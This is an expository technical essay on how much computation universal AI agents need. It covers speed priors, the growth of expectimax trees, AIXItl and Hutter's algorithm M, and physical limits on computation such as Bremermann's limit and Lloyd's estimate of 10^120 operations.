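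The search is of limited use to an agent because it needs a quick way to check each solution. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that reinforcement learning lacks such a check, since no quick test confirms that a policy is the best one. One can quickly check whether a program reproduces the data by running it and comparing the output. But Solomonoff induction requires a weighted sum over all programs that reproduce the data, and the search stops at the first one it finds.

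### Speed priors

A speed prior applies Levin's trade-off between length and time to the weights in the sum. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed that all data that take more than t steps to compute should have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t.

His definition uses coin tosses. A machine starts with a small allowance of time and tosses a coin whenever the allowance runs out. Heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. The machine also tosses a coin to choose each new bit of the program, and each bit halves the allowance. Each bit therefore lowers the program's weight twice, once through the toss and once through the lost time. An l-bit program that runs for T steps has a weight of about 2^(-2l)/T. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*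 (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) calls this prior S_Fast and introduces a variant, S_Kt, with the weight 2^(-l)/T.

Suppose a 20-bit program that needs 2^40 steps and a 30-bit program that needs 2^10 steps both fit the data. The Solomonoff prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times as much weight as the faster one. S_Fast gives the faster program 1,024 times as much weight as the shorter one, and S_Kt gives it about a million times as much.

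Both priors are computable to any relative accuracy, and Filan and colleagues were the first to work out how long this takes. Their method runs the phases of Levin's search and adds up the weights of the programs that print the data x, stopping when the remaining programs can change the total only slightly. For S_Fast, everything after phase i adds at most 2^-i. A string of n bits has a prior of at least about 2^-2n, so a little over 2n phases are enough, and the time is exponential in n. For S_Kt, the remainder after phase i shrinks much more slowly and could be as large as 2/(i+1). Their method then needs exponentially many phases in n, and since each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before, the time is doubly exponential. For 20 bits and an accuracy of 10%, leaving out smaller factors, S_Fast takes about 44 phases, while S_Kt takes about 20 million, and the last of those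 would take more than 2^20,000,000 steps.

The following table gives the main results. A sequence is polynomial-time if some program prints its first n bits in a number of steps that grows polynomially in n.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | about 2^-2l/T | 2^-l/T |
| Time to compute, any data of n bits | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to compute, polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |
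| Proved to learn | deterministic polynomial-time sequences | these, and random data with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time |

Over the first n bits of a deterministic polynomial-time sequence, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows at most in proportion to log n. Solomonoff's predictor does better, since its total error stays finite, but log n grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand bits and a million. For random data, S_Kt comes close to a predictor that uses the true probabilities, with an expected extra loss of at most about √(n log n) over n bits. Whether S_Fast also learns random data is an open question. S_Fast counts program length twice, which in effect squares the probability it assigns to the data. The proof then gives only a bound proportional to n, which is too weak to show that S_Fast learns.

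Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all data. The proof again builds a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. If a program could approximate S_Kt in polynomial time, the sequence built against it would also be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor would have to make few errors on it. But the predictor would get every bit wrong, which is a contradiction. A predictor that learns all polynomial-time sequences must therefore take more than polynomial time on some of them.

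The most encouraging entry in the table is the polynomial time for S_Fast on polynomial-time sequences, which include most of what anyone would hope to predict. But the time is polynomial only in n, the amount of data. If a K-bit program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, the proof's bound on the time to compute the prior contains the factor 2^(2K) × f(n), and computing the probability of the next bit adds a factor of up to about n^4. The term 2^(2K) is about 10^12 for a 20-bit program, 10^60 for a 100-bit program, and about 10^3,237 for a program as long as Horne's. These are upper bounds on one method, and they are far above the time that Filan and colleagues can prove is necessary.

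## The cost of planning over every future

The mixture assigns a probability to each possible future. To choose an action by brute force, the agent must also evaluate all of those futures. Their number grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the agent already knows which program produces its percepts.

### A tree with sixteen leaves

Suppose an agent has two pulls left, each on either lever L or lever R, and its only percept is the reward, which is 1 or 0. L gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. R gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the first of two equally likely programs is running, and with probability 0.1 if the second is.

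The expectimax tree starts at the present with one branch for each of the two levers. Each branch splits in two, one for a reward of 1 and one for a reward of 0, so four histories are possible after the first pull. Each history then branches in the same way for the second pull, giving 16 leaves, each a complete future. In one of them, the agent pulls R twice and gets a reward of 1 each time, for a total of 2.

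The agent works from the leaves back to the root. If R has just paid, the first program now has a probability of 0.9, so R will pay again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If R has just failed to pay, it will pay on the next pull with probability 0.18. The table gives the expected total over both pulls.

| Result of first pull | Probability | Total if L is next | Total if R is next | Better total |
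|---|---|---|---|---|
| L pays | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| L does not pay | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| R pays | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| R does not pay | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

Starting with L is worth 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.20, and starting with R is worth 0.5 × 1.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.21, so the agent pulls R. This decision depends on two of the 16 leaves, the ones in which R pays and the agent pulls it again. Without them, R would be worth 1.10 and the agent would pull L. Brute-force search visits every leaf because there is no way to tell in advance which ones will matter.

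### Leaves and policies

With A possible actions and E possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of leaves by A·E, so a tree with horizon h has (A·E)^h leaves. With two actions and two percepts, ten cycles give 4^10 = 1,048,576 leaves. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) give the same formula for the time a full search takes and call it "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon. Their agent samples some of the futures instead.

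One could also list every policy and pick the best, which is how Hutter first defines the agent in his 2003 article. Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe a policy as a tree with an action at the top and, for each observation that may follow, a smaller policy for the remaining cycles. With A actions and E percepts, the number of policies for h cycles is therefore N_h = A × (N_(h−1))^E. Two actions and two percepts give 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 policies for one to four cycles. Over ten cycles, each policy must fix an action for every sequence of percepts the agent might have received, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 choices and 2^1,023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. This growth is doubly exponential, since the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

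The next table compares the two methods for two actions and two percepts, assuming a computer that visits a trillion leaves per second.

| Horizon | Leaves | Time to visit them | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | negligible | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | negligible | 128 |
| 10 | about 10^6 | a millionth of a second | 2^1,023 |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 second | 2^1,048,575 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days | 2^1,073,741,823 |
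| 50 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years | 2^(2^50 − 1) |

Searching the tree takes far less computation than listing every policy because the best action after R pays does not depend on what the agent would have done if R had not paid. Expectimax solves the two cases separately, while the list of policies contains every combination of their possible solutions. Hutter proves that both methods choose the same actions, so the agent can avoid the doubly exponential computation by not listing the policies.

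Expectimax needs little memory, so the obstacle is the 40 billion years it would take to run. A program can follow one future to its end, back up one step, try the next percept, and continue this way through the whole tree. It has to store only the future it is examining, plus one running average and one best value so far for each cycle. With a horizon of 50, that is about a hundred numbers and the space to run one program at a time.

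Faster computers extend the horizon only slowly. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains in intelligence. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, is growing about tenfold per year. At that rate, the horizon of the agent with the two levers could grow by about five cycles every three years.

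### Why AIXI cannot merge branches

Ordinary planners avoid much of this work by merging branches that lead to the same situation. In the lever problem, the order of past results doesn't matter, so the agent only needs to know how many pulls remain, how often R has paid and how often it has not. With ten pulls, the tree has 349,525 decision points but at most 220 different situations. A planner can compute the value of each situation once and reuse it.

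A state is a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) gives several examples. In classical physics, the positions of all objects at two consecutive times are essentially enough. In a toy problem from the paper, each observation is a coin toss and the reward depends on the last two tosses, so four states are enough for histories of any length.

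AIXI uses the whole history as its state, and since the history gets longer in every cycle, no state occurs twice. It can't replace the history with a summary because any detail of the past may matter to some program in its mixture. For example, the two lever programs make the same predictions after "L does not pay, then R pays" as after "R pays, then L does not pay". But AIXI also considers a program in which the hundredth pull pays only if the first pull was L. This program can make the two histories differ slightly in value, however small its weight, so an exact planner must evaluate both.

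Learning is also harder because no history ever repeats. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes that this rules out every learning method that counts how often a state occurs. Having infinitely many states would be less of an obstacle if states could recur. A random walk on the whole numbers, for example, has infinitely many states, but it can return to zero and then continue as before. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the lack of any repetition as the crucial difference between history-based problems and the usual models with infinitely many states.

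In 2003 Hutter thought it was impossible to effectively reduce the number of states, because there is no obvious universal measure of how similar two histories are. In a 2008 paper he nevertheless looked for a function that maps histories to a small number of states while keeping what is relevant to the rewards. This is difficult because relevance depends on the task. Hutter notes that small details of an image are irrelevant when driving a car, but may distinguish an original from a copy when buying a painting.

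### Chess with and without the rules

The best-known estimate of the size of such a tree is for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves per position, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes 1,000^40 = 10^120 games. This is (A·E)^h with A = E = 30 and h = 40, except that Shannon rounded 900 up to 1,000. He wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That bound is correct but very loose, since 10^120 microseconds is about 3 × 10^106 years.

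Chess has far fewer positions than games. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10^43 positions. The computer scientist John Tromp gives a better estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, based on a random sample of 2 million positions. With help from others, he found for each one either a legal game that reaches it or a proof that none exists. There are thus about 2 × 10^75 games for every position, and a planner that evaluated each position only once would reduce its work by about that factor. At a trillion positions per second, it would still need 10^25 years and enough memory to store the results.

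Even in chess, the pieces on the board do not fully summarise the history. The right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, and a player can claim a draw when a position occurs three times. Shannon included castling in his definition of a position but ignored the repetition rule for simplicity.

AIXI starts without knowing the rules of chess, so its tree is much larger than Shannon's. Hutter expects it to make many illegal moves at first, which the environment could treat as losses. Suppose each action consists of a starting square and a target square, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 actions. Each percept consists of the opponent's move, encoded the same way, and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4,096 × 3 = 12,288 percepts. Over 40 cycles, the tree has about 10^308 leaves.

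If the percept shows the whole board instead, the number rises to about 10^3,015, because each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold any of twelve kinds of piece. Almost all of these futures include something impossible in a legal game, such as a board with nine white kings.

Experience makes futures that break the rules of chess improbable but does not eliminate them. After a thousand legal games, the mixture still contains programs that follow the rules for exactly a thousand games and then put a second white king on the board. An exact calculation has to include their predictions, however little they contribute.

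An agent that has to learn the rules also needs a longer horizon. For a player who already knows them, successive games are independent, and Hutter shows that any horizon reaching the end of the current game leads to the same move. An agent that is still learning may accept losing one game to learn something useful for the next, but only if its horizon covers both. Planning over two games squares the number of leaves, from 10^308 to 10^616.

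### Trees that are too large after one step

Planning can be infeasible even with a horizon of one cycle and no uncertainty. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a number of towns. If an action is a complete route, 30 towns give about 4.4 × 10^30 possible actions, and checking a trillion per second would take 140 billion years. An expectimax agent that knows all the distances picks the shortest route at its first attempt, but only because its definition includes this complete search. Hutter calls such a solution unacceptable in terms of performance.

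He suggests the following sizes for an agent at least as complex as a human being, with a video camera for input and a monitor for output.

| Quantity | Size | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in one action and one percept together | 2^16 | 8 kilobytes |
| Cycles so far | 2^24 | 194 days at one cycle per second |
| Cycles in a lifetime | 2^32 | 136 years at one cycle per second |
| Possible pairs of action and percept | 2^65,536 | about 2 × 10^19,728 |

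With a horizon of one cycle, the tree has 2^65,536 leaves. A search through all programs as long as Horne's chess program would test only about 10^1,618 candidates. If a computer could handle one leaf today and became ten times more powerful every year, it would take almost 20,000 years before it could handle this one-step tree. A tree for the agent's whole lifetime would have 2^(2^48) leaves, a number with about 85 trillion digits.

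If actions account for half of the 65,536 bits, the agent has about 10^9,864 possible actions, too many to list. Hutter notes that the agent's lifetime is far too short to try every possible output or receive every possible input. It is also too short for the agent to rely on seeing the same input again, so merging branches would help little even if a single percept were a sufficient state.

### Planning and induction together

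Each leaf needs a weight from the mixture. Computing the time-bounded mixture once takes on the order of E·k·2^l·t steps, where k is the current cycle, and a straightforward planner does this for every leaf. Hutter states that a better organised calculation avoids the factor E·k. The number of steps needed to choose one action is then of the order

```
(A·E)^h × 2^l × t
```

The table applies this formula to an agent with two actions, two percepts and a time bound of 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs a trillion steps per second.

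| Horizon h | Program length l | Steps | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.2 × 10^9 | 4 milliseconds |
| 10 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 20 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37 years |
| 10 | 40 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37 years |
| 20 | 40 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 38 million years |
| 50 | 100 | 1.6 × 10^63 | 5 × 10^43 years |

For this agent, adding one cycle to the horizon increases the computation as much as adding two bits to the program length, which is why two of the rows are the same. With the sizes Hutter proposes for a human-like agent, adding one cycle increases the computation as much as adding 65,536 bits.

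The agent has to combine the predictions of all the programs before it compares its actions. Planning for each program separately would let it use whatever shortcuts each program offers, but averaging the resulting values can overestimate what the agent can achieve. In the lever problem, if the agent knew that the first program was running, it would pull R twice for an expected total of 1.8. If it knew that the second was running, it would pull L twice for 1.2. The average is 1.5, but the best the agent can achieve is 1.21, because it does not know which program is running when it makes its first choice.

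Hutter compares this agent with a specialist that knows the true environment and also plans by brute force. If the environment's program takes t steps, the specialist needs at least (A·E)^h × t steps, so the universal agent takes about 2^l times as long. This factor comes from not knowing the environment and does not depend on the horizon. When the task is to predict a sequence of bits, the horizon is one and the tree has only four leaves, so planning adds almost no computation to prediction.

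Hutter points out that in chess, even if the factor 2^l did not matter, the universal agent would only match a brute-force player, which plays very poorly when given a reasonable amount of time. By Shannon's figures, there are 10^12 possible continuations over the next four moves by each side. A computer that examines a trillion continuations per second can search these in one second, but searching five moves ahead takes 17 minutes. With three minutes to think, the player can therefore search only four moves ahead. Few games end that soon, so a player rewarded only at the end of a game usually assigns all its moves the same value.

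Shannon proposed scoring the position at the end of each continuation, for instance by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn. He also wanted the machine to examine only the more promising moves. The brute-force calculation does neither. If l is at least 5,376 bits, the programs considered could include one that plays chess as well as Horne's, but the mixture would use it only to predict an opponent's moves, not to choose the agent's own.

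## AIXItl, the version with limits on time and program length

AIXItl is a computable agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 together with AIXI. It treats programs of up to l bits as possible policies, runs each for up to t steps per cycle, and takes the action that comes with the best justification. A policy can choose its action by any method, including shortcuts that a brute-force planner never takes. For example, a good chess program could choose AIXItl's moves, whereas the brute-force agent would use that program only to predict an opponent. Each program also keeps its memory from one cycle to the next, so it doesn't have to start again from the first percept.

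### Why a policy has to justify itself

In each cycle, AIXItl must choose among the actions output by up to 2^l programs. Ideally, it would compare the programs' policies by their expected reward, averaged over all of AIXI's environments, but that average is uncomputable, and approximating it by brute force would again require planning over every future. Hutter therefore requires each program to output, along with its action, a number w that is supposed to equal the reward its policy would collect from now until the horizon. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest w.

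Without a check on the claims, a one-line program that always claims a billion would be chosen every time. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its claim never exceeds its policy's true expected reward, in any cycle and after any history. Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation. Its claim may be too low by any amount. Rewards are non-negative, so a program that always claims 0 is valid, but AIXItl will not follow it if another admitted program has a positive claim.

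Lower bounds of this kind can be proved even though the expected reward is uncomputable. Suppose a program finds a 20-bit environment that reproduces the whole history, and calculates that its policy would earn a total reward of 50 there. That environment contributes 50 × 2^-20 to the expected reward, and the others can only add to it, so a claim of 50 × 2^-20 is valid. If the program also finds a 21-bit environment in which it would earn 40, it can raise its claim to 70 × 2^-20. (These numbers are tiny because, as in AIXI's equation, Hutter doesn't divide the weights by their total.) With more time, a program can find more environments and better actions. Hutter shows that there are provably valid programs whose claims come as close as desired to the highest expected reward any policy could achieve.

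### The algorithm

AIXItl limits program length to l, time per cycle to t and proof length to l_P. It runs the first three steps once, before it interacts with the environment, and repeats the others in every cycle.

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which such a proof turns up.
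2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not finished within t steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim for that cycle to 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.
4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and go back to step 4.

All the programs receive the actual history, including actions that other programs suggested, so AIXItl can switch to a program it has never followed. It also keeps programs that would have acted differently in the past, because one of them may later have the best claim.

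### The theorem and its two costs

Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with any program of at most l bits that needs at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most l_P bits. In every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's highest claim is at least as high as that program's. Roughly speaking, he writes, if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, then AIXItl is such a solution. AIXItl itself is a short program, since its length grows only with the logarithm of l × t × l_P. Its running time is of the order

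```
setup:       l_P^2 × 2^l_P
each cycle:  2^l × t
```

The horizon doesn't appear in either line. For the agent with two actions and two percepts, l = 20, t = 1,000 and a horizon of 20, brute-force planning took 37 years per action on a computer performing a trillion steps per second. AIXItl needs about a millisecond per action after setup. But each policy still has to do its own planning, and find support for its claim, within 1,000 steps.

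The setup cost comes from checking 2^l_P strings. A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas in the list. To check one formula, the procedure may have to look back through the entire proof for the formulas it follows from, so checking a whole proof takes on the order of l_P^2 steps. (The version from 2000 had l_P instead of l_P^2, which makes little difference next to 2^l_P.)

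The setup takes far longer than the cycles because a proof about a program is longer than the program. The proof's last line states that the program is a valid approximation, so it has to include the program's text and define a universal machine and expected reward. The proof also needs all the steps that lead up to this line. The next table uses t = 1,000 and a trillion steps per second, and ignores constant factors.

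| l | l_P | Setup | Each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 29 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 100 | 4 × 10^14 years | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 200 | 2 × 10^45 years | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 400 | 10^106 years | 18 minutes |

Even these proofs are unrealistically short, since 400 bits is only fifty characters of text. Software that people have proved correct gives a better idea of the ratio of proof length to program length. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) lists six such systems, whose proofs are between about 2 and 19 times as long as their code. The operating-system kernel seL4 has the highest ratio, with 165,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. These proofs establish properties other than valid approximation, and people usually leave routine steps for software to fill in, whereas AIXItl's proofs must contain every step. If a program as long as Horne's 5,376-bit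 chess program needed a proof 19 times its length, the setup would take about 10^30,758 steps, compared with 10^1,621 for each cycle.

The setup doesn't depend on the environment, so in principle someone could do it once and copy the list of programs into every later agent. But an agent that has to do the setup itself earns no reward until it finishes. *Goedel Machines*, which proposes programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove that doing so is worthwhile, describes an environment where the best policy is to keep pressing a lever. A very short proof could show that the agent should interrupt the setup and start pressing, but AIXItl has no step at which it could act on such a proof.

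Hutter also mentions a way to make some of the proofs easy. A program that checks its own claim in every cycle, and outputs 0 whenever it can't confirm the claim, is valid by construction. An agent that built one fixed check of this kind into every program could skip the search for proofs, but checking would use some of each program's t steps, and policies with a less direct justification would be at a disadvantage.

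### Good policies that AIXItl ignores

The most serious limitation Hutter concedes is that a policy may choose good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them. Suppose a chess program needs 900 of the 1,000 steps it is allowed to pick a move. If it can support its claim only by simulating complete games against possible opponents, a 40-move game would take 36,000 steps for its own moves alone. It must therefore claim 0, and AIXItl will prefer a much weaker player that moves instantly and can show that it would win an occasional game.

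Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, any policy finds good actions without some process of justification. But he admits that this process may not translate into a lower bound on expected reward in a reasonable time. A chess player who moves a knight to the centre because that has usually worked well has a justification, but AIXItl cannot use it. Some valid programs may also have no proof of their validity, or only a proof longer than l_P.

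Another problem is that AIXItl may switch policies in every cycle. Hutter compares this with taking over a chess game from another player, whose strategy may be hard to continue. He expects less trouble when tasks fall into separate episodes, since one player can easily replace another between games.

Switching between programs can also make AIXItl do worse than every program it runs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares claims, not the rewards AIXItl receives. For example, suppose a known environment has two cycles left, and the weights are ignored. Program P would earn 0 now and 10 in the next cycle, so its claim is 10. Program Q would earn 1 in each cycle, so its claim is 2. AIXItl follows P and earns 0. In the second cycle, P runs out of time and its claim drops to 0, which is still valid. Q's claim is now 1, so AIXItl follows Q and earns 1. AIXItl has earned 1 in total,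 whereas P alone would have earned 10 and Q alone 2. The theorem still holds, since AIXItl had the highest available claim in both cycles. Larger limits make this less likely, because they bring the best claims closer to the true optimum in every cycle. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow.

He thinks AIXItl resembles human thinking, in which people consider several reactions, estimate the consequences of each and choose the best. In his view, AIXItl is inferior only in the computation it needs, not in the quality of its outputs. That is too generous if the limits are fixed, because the quality also suffers when AIXItl ignores a good policy or abandons one halfway.

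### Removing the limits on environments

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) defines UCAI, a computable agent with no fixed limit on the length or running time of its programs. UCAI considers only environments written in a language in which every program stops, such as a typed lambda calculus. This restriction avoids the halting problem, as Hibbard's loop programs do, but still allows a broad class of environments, since such a language can express any Turing machine with a time limit.

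There are still infinitely many environments, but UCAI can add up the contributions of their programs in order of length and stop when the rest can no longer affect its choice. Suppose the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the programs not yet run have a combined weight of 0.01. If the programs so far contribute 0.61 to the value of action L and 0.50 to that of R, the remaining ones could raise R to at most 0.51, so UCAI chooses L without running them. Katayama proves that UCAI can compute the value of every action to any precision.

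This procedure never ends if two actions have exactly the same value. To avoid this, Katayama lowers each program's weight by a tiny random fraction, for instance less than 2^-64. An exact tie between different actions then has probability 0, so the agent reaches a decision with probability 1.

Katayama calls UCAI more powerful than AIXItl because it covers more environments. His comparison treats l and t as limits on environment programs, as in the time-bounded mixture. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that Hutter's work includes limits on both environment programs and policies. In the final algorithm, l and t apply to policies. UCAI plans by expectimax instead of searching over policies, so its computation still grows exponentially with the horizon, and a close decision may require it to run a huge number of programs. Katayama describes the time saved by leaving out long programs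 as unpredictable. If there is a deadline, UCAI can act on the values it has computed so far, but it is then not guaranteed to have found the best action. UCAI is computable without fixed limits on its environments, but this does not show that it could be run in practice.

### The constants in an optimal algorithm

AIXItl takes no more steps per cycle as the number of cycles increases, and the setup's contribution to the average number of steps per cycle approaches zero as the number of cycles grows without limit. With l = 20, t = 1,000 and l_P = 100, the setup takes as many steps as 10^25 cycles, so this asymptotic average is a poor estimate for any agent that runs for fewer cycles.

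An even stronger result has the same weakness. In 2002 Hutter described an algorithm, M, that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it. M divides its time among three tasks. It spends 10% searching through proofs for programs that solve the problem within a proven time bound, and another 10% computing these bounds for the input x. The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes. If p is a program that provably solves the problem within t_p(x) steps, then

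```
time of M on x  ≤  5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p
```

The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Most time bounds are quick to compute, so for long inputs the first term usually dominates, and M is at most about five times slower than p. Nobody has to know p beforehand. Some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones, but M avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without proofs.

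M runs only one candidate at a time, so unlike Levin's search, it does not multiply the running time by 2^l. The exponential factor appears in the constants instead. If the shortest proof about p has b bits, c_p is of the order 40 × 2^(b+1) × b^2.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n^3 steps. Nobody knew whether a method taking on the order of n^2 log n steps existed, but if one does and has a proof, M will take at most five times as long as that method for large enough n. Suppose the proof has 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. Then c_p is about 10^309, and the standard method takes that many steps only when n is about 10^103. For any matrix that would fit in a computer, M would normally finish by running the standard method, which it has from the start, taking up to five times as long as usual.

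Hutter presents his theorem partly as a warning about O() notation, which leaves out constant factors, so that a factor of 10^42 counts the same as a factor of 1. He asks whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. The examples he knew suggested it does, though he thought this might only reflect our inability to find better ones.

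The constants can even contain the solution to a hard problem. Hutter notes that with enough setup time, AIXItl could break RSA encryption. If l is well above 1,024 bits, there is a program for every 1,024-bit prime that contains the prime and tries it as a factor of the public number. One of these programs succeeds almost immediately. The time bound t can therefore be small, but only because AIXItl searches for the factor by running a separate program for each prime.

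Schmidhuber writes that additive constants are generally preferable to multiplicative ones, but that either can make a universal method infeasible. *Goedel Machines* states that the constants in AIXItl and M are typically far greater than 10^1000. According to *POWERPLAY* (2011), people don't use such universal methods for everything because most real problems are so small that the constants matter.

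Schmidhuber proposes bias-optimality as an alternative to asymptotic optimality that takes constant factors into account. A search that assigns each program a probability in advance is bias-optimal if, in a total time T, it finds every solution that a program of probability P can produce and check within P × T steps. If a program of length l has probability 2^-l, the search can still take 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its solution, as in Levin's search. The only way to reduce this factor is to start with probabilities that favour the right programs.

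## How much computation the visible universe allows

A task of 10^120 steps is infeasible, rather than only slow, if it needs more operations than physics allows. A lasting limit has to be based on energy, time and the speed of light, because an estimate based on present-day computers would soon go out of date.

### Bremermann's limit

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. He assumed that a computer represents its bits by energy levels. The energy available to a mass m is at most mc². By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement that lasts a time Δt can separate two energies only if they differ by at least h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. The computer can therefore read at most mc²/h bits in one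 second. For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10^47, which Bremermann rounded up.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^27 grams and is less than 10^10 years old. A computer of that mass running for 10^10 years could process about 4 × 10^92 bits, or roughly 10^93 (about 2^309). Bremermann concluded that faster machines alone would not solve chess, with its 10^120 sequences of moves, or recognise patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 black and white cells, which has 2^10,000 possible patterns. His figures do not support his further claim that a search over 300 two-valued variables is out of reach. There are only 2 × 10^90 combinations, and at one bit for each, the Earth-sized computer would finish in 54 million years.

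Bremermann told a colleague, W. W. Bledsoe, about the conjecture in 1960, and Bledsoe (1961) published first, in *A Basic Limitation on the Speed of Digital Computers*. By Bremermann's account, Bledsoe showed that fetching information from memory takes at least 10^-20 seconds, because light needs time to cross the memory, and even a two-bit memory has a minimum size if its density is at most 20 grams per cubic centimetre. This limits the speed of a serial machine, but not the total output of many machines running in parallel.

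### Operations per unit of energy

The modern limit uses a theorem that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published in 1998 in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. An elementary operation changes a physical system into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. If E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is h/2π, then

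```
time for one operation   ≥  π ħ / 2E
operations per second    ≤  2E / π ħ
```

The proof, which *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces, is short. A quantum system with one exact energy never changes observably. A system that does change is a mixture of energy levels, and each level behaves like the hand of a clock that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state is perfectly distinguishable from the old one when the weighted average of all the hands is zero, both horizontally and vertically. If level E_n has weight p_n, this means

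```
Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) = 0    and    Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ) = 0
```

For every x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the levels gives 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ), because the cosine and sine averages are both zero, so t ≥ πħ/2E.

One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10^33 operations per second. A kilogram of matter allows 5.4 × 10^50 if all its energy, mc², is used, so Bremermann's conjecture was within a factor of three. Parallel computing doesn't raise the total, because dividing the energy among a thousand logic gates makes each one run a thousand times more slowly than a single gate using all of it would.

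The energy must be present during the operation, but the computer need not use it up. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) counts only the energy of the interactions that drive the logic gates and finds that, by this measure, quantum computers reach the limit. Ordinary electronics falls far short of it because each gate moves millions of electrons.

### From energy to 10^120 operations

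In *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, Lloyd (2002) applied the theorem to everything within the horizon, the boundary of the region from which light has had time to reach us. He drops factors such as 2/π throughout, and treats the horizon as lying at a distance of ct, where t is the age of the universe, although expansion has carried it further away. With his density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and the current age of 13.8 billion years, the calculation is:

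```
volume (ct)^3             (1.3 × 10^26 m)^3     ≈  2 × 10^78 m^3
mass                      × 10^-27 kg/m^3       ≈  2 × 10^51 kg
energy                    × c^2                 ≈  2 × 10^68 J
operations per second     ÷ ħ                   ≈  2 × 10^102
operations since Big Bang × 4.4 × 10^17 s       ≈  8 × 10^119
```

The last line is the 10^120 figure that other authors usually quote. Multiplying the present rate by the universe's full age is reasonable because the matter now within the horizon has had about the same energy for most of that time.

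Lloyd also gives a version that needs no measured density. The universe is close to its critical density, at which the outward motion of the galaxies just balances their gravity. This density is roughly 1/(Gt²), where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting it gives

```
operations  ≈  ρ c^5 t^4 / ħ  ≈  t^2 c^5 / (G ħ)  =  (t / t_P)^2
```

Here t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. The total grows with the square of the age because an older universe has had more time to compute and has more matter within its horizon.

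Lloyd estimates the memory by calculating how many bits the same energy could register if it were all converted into radiation, the form with the most possible arrangements. If only photons are counted, the radiation would have a temperature of about 19 kelvin and could register 7 × 10^11 bits per cubic metre, or 1.5 × 10^90 in the whole volume. In general, the number of bits is about the number of operations raised to the power 3/4. Each of the 10^90 bits could therefore have changed about 10^30 times.

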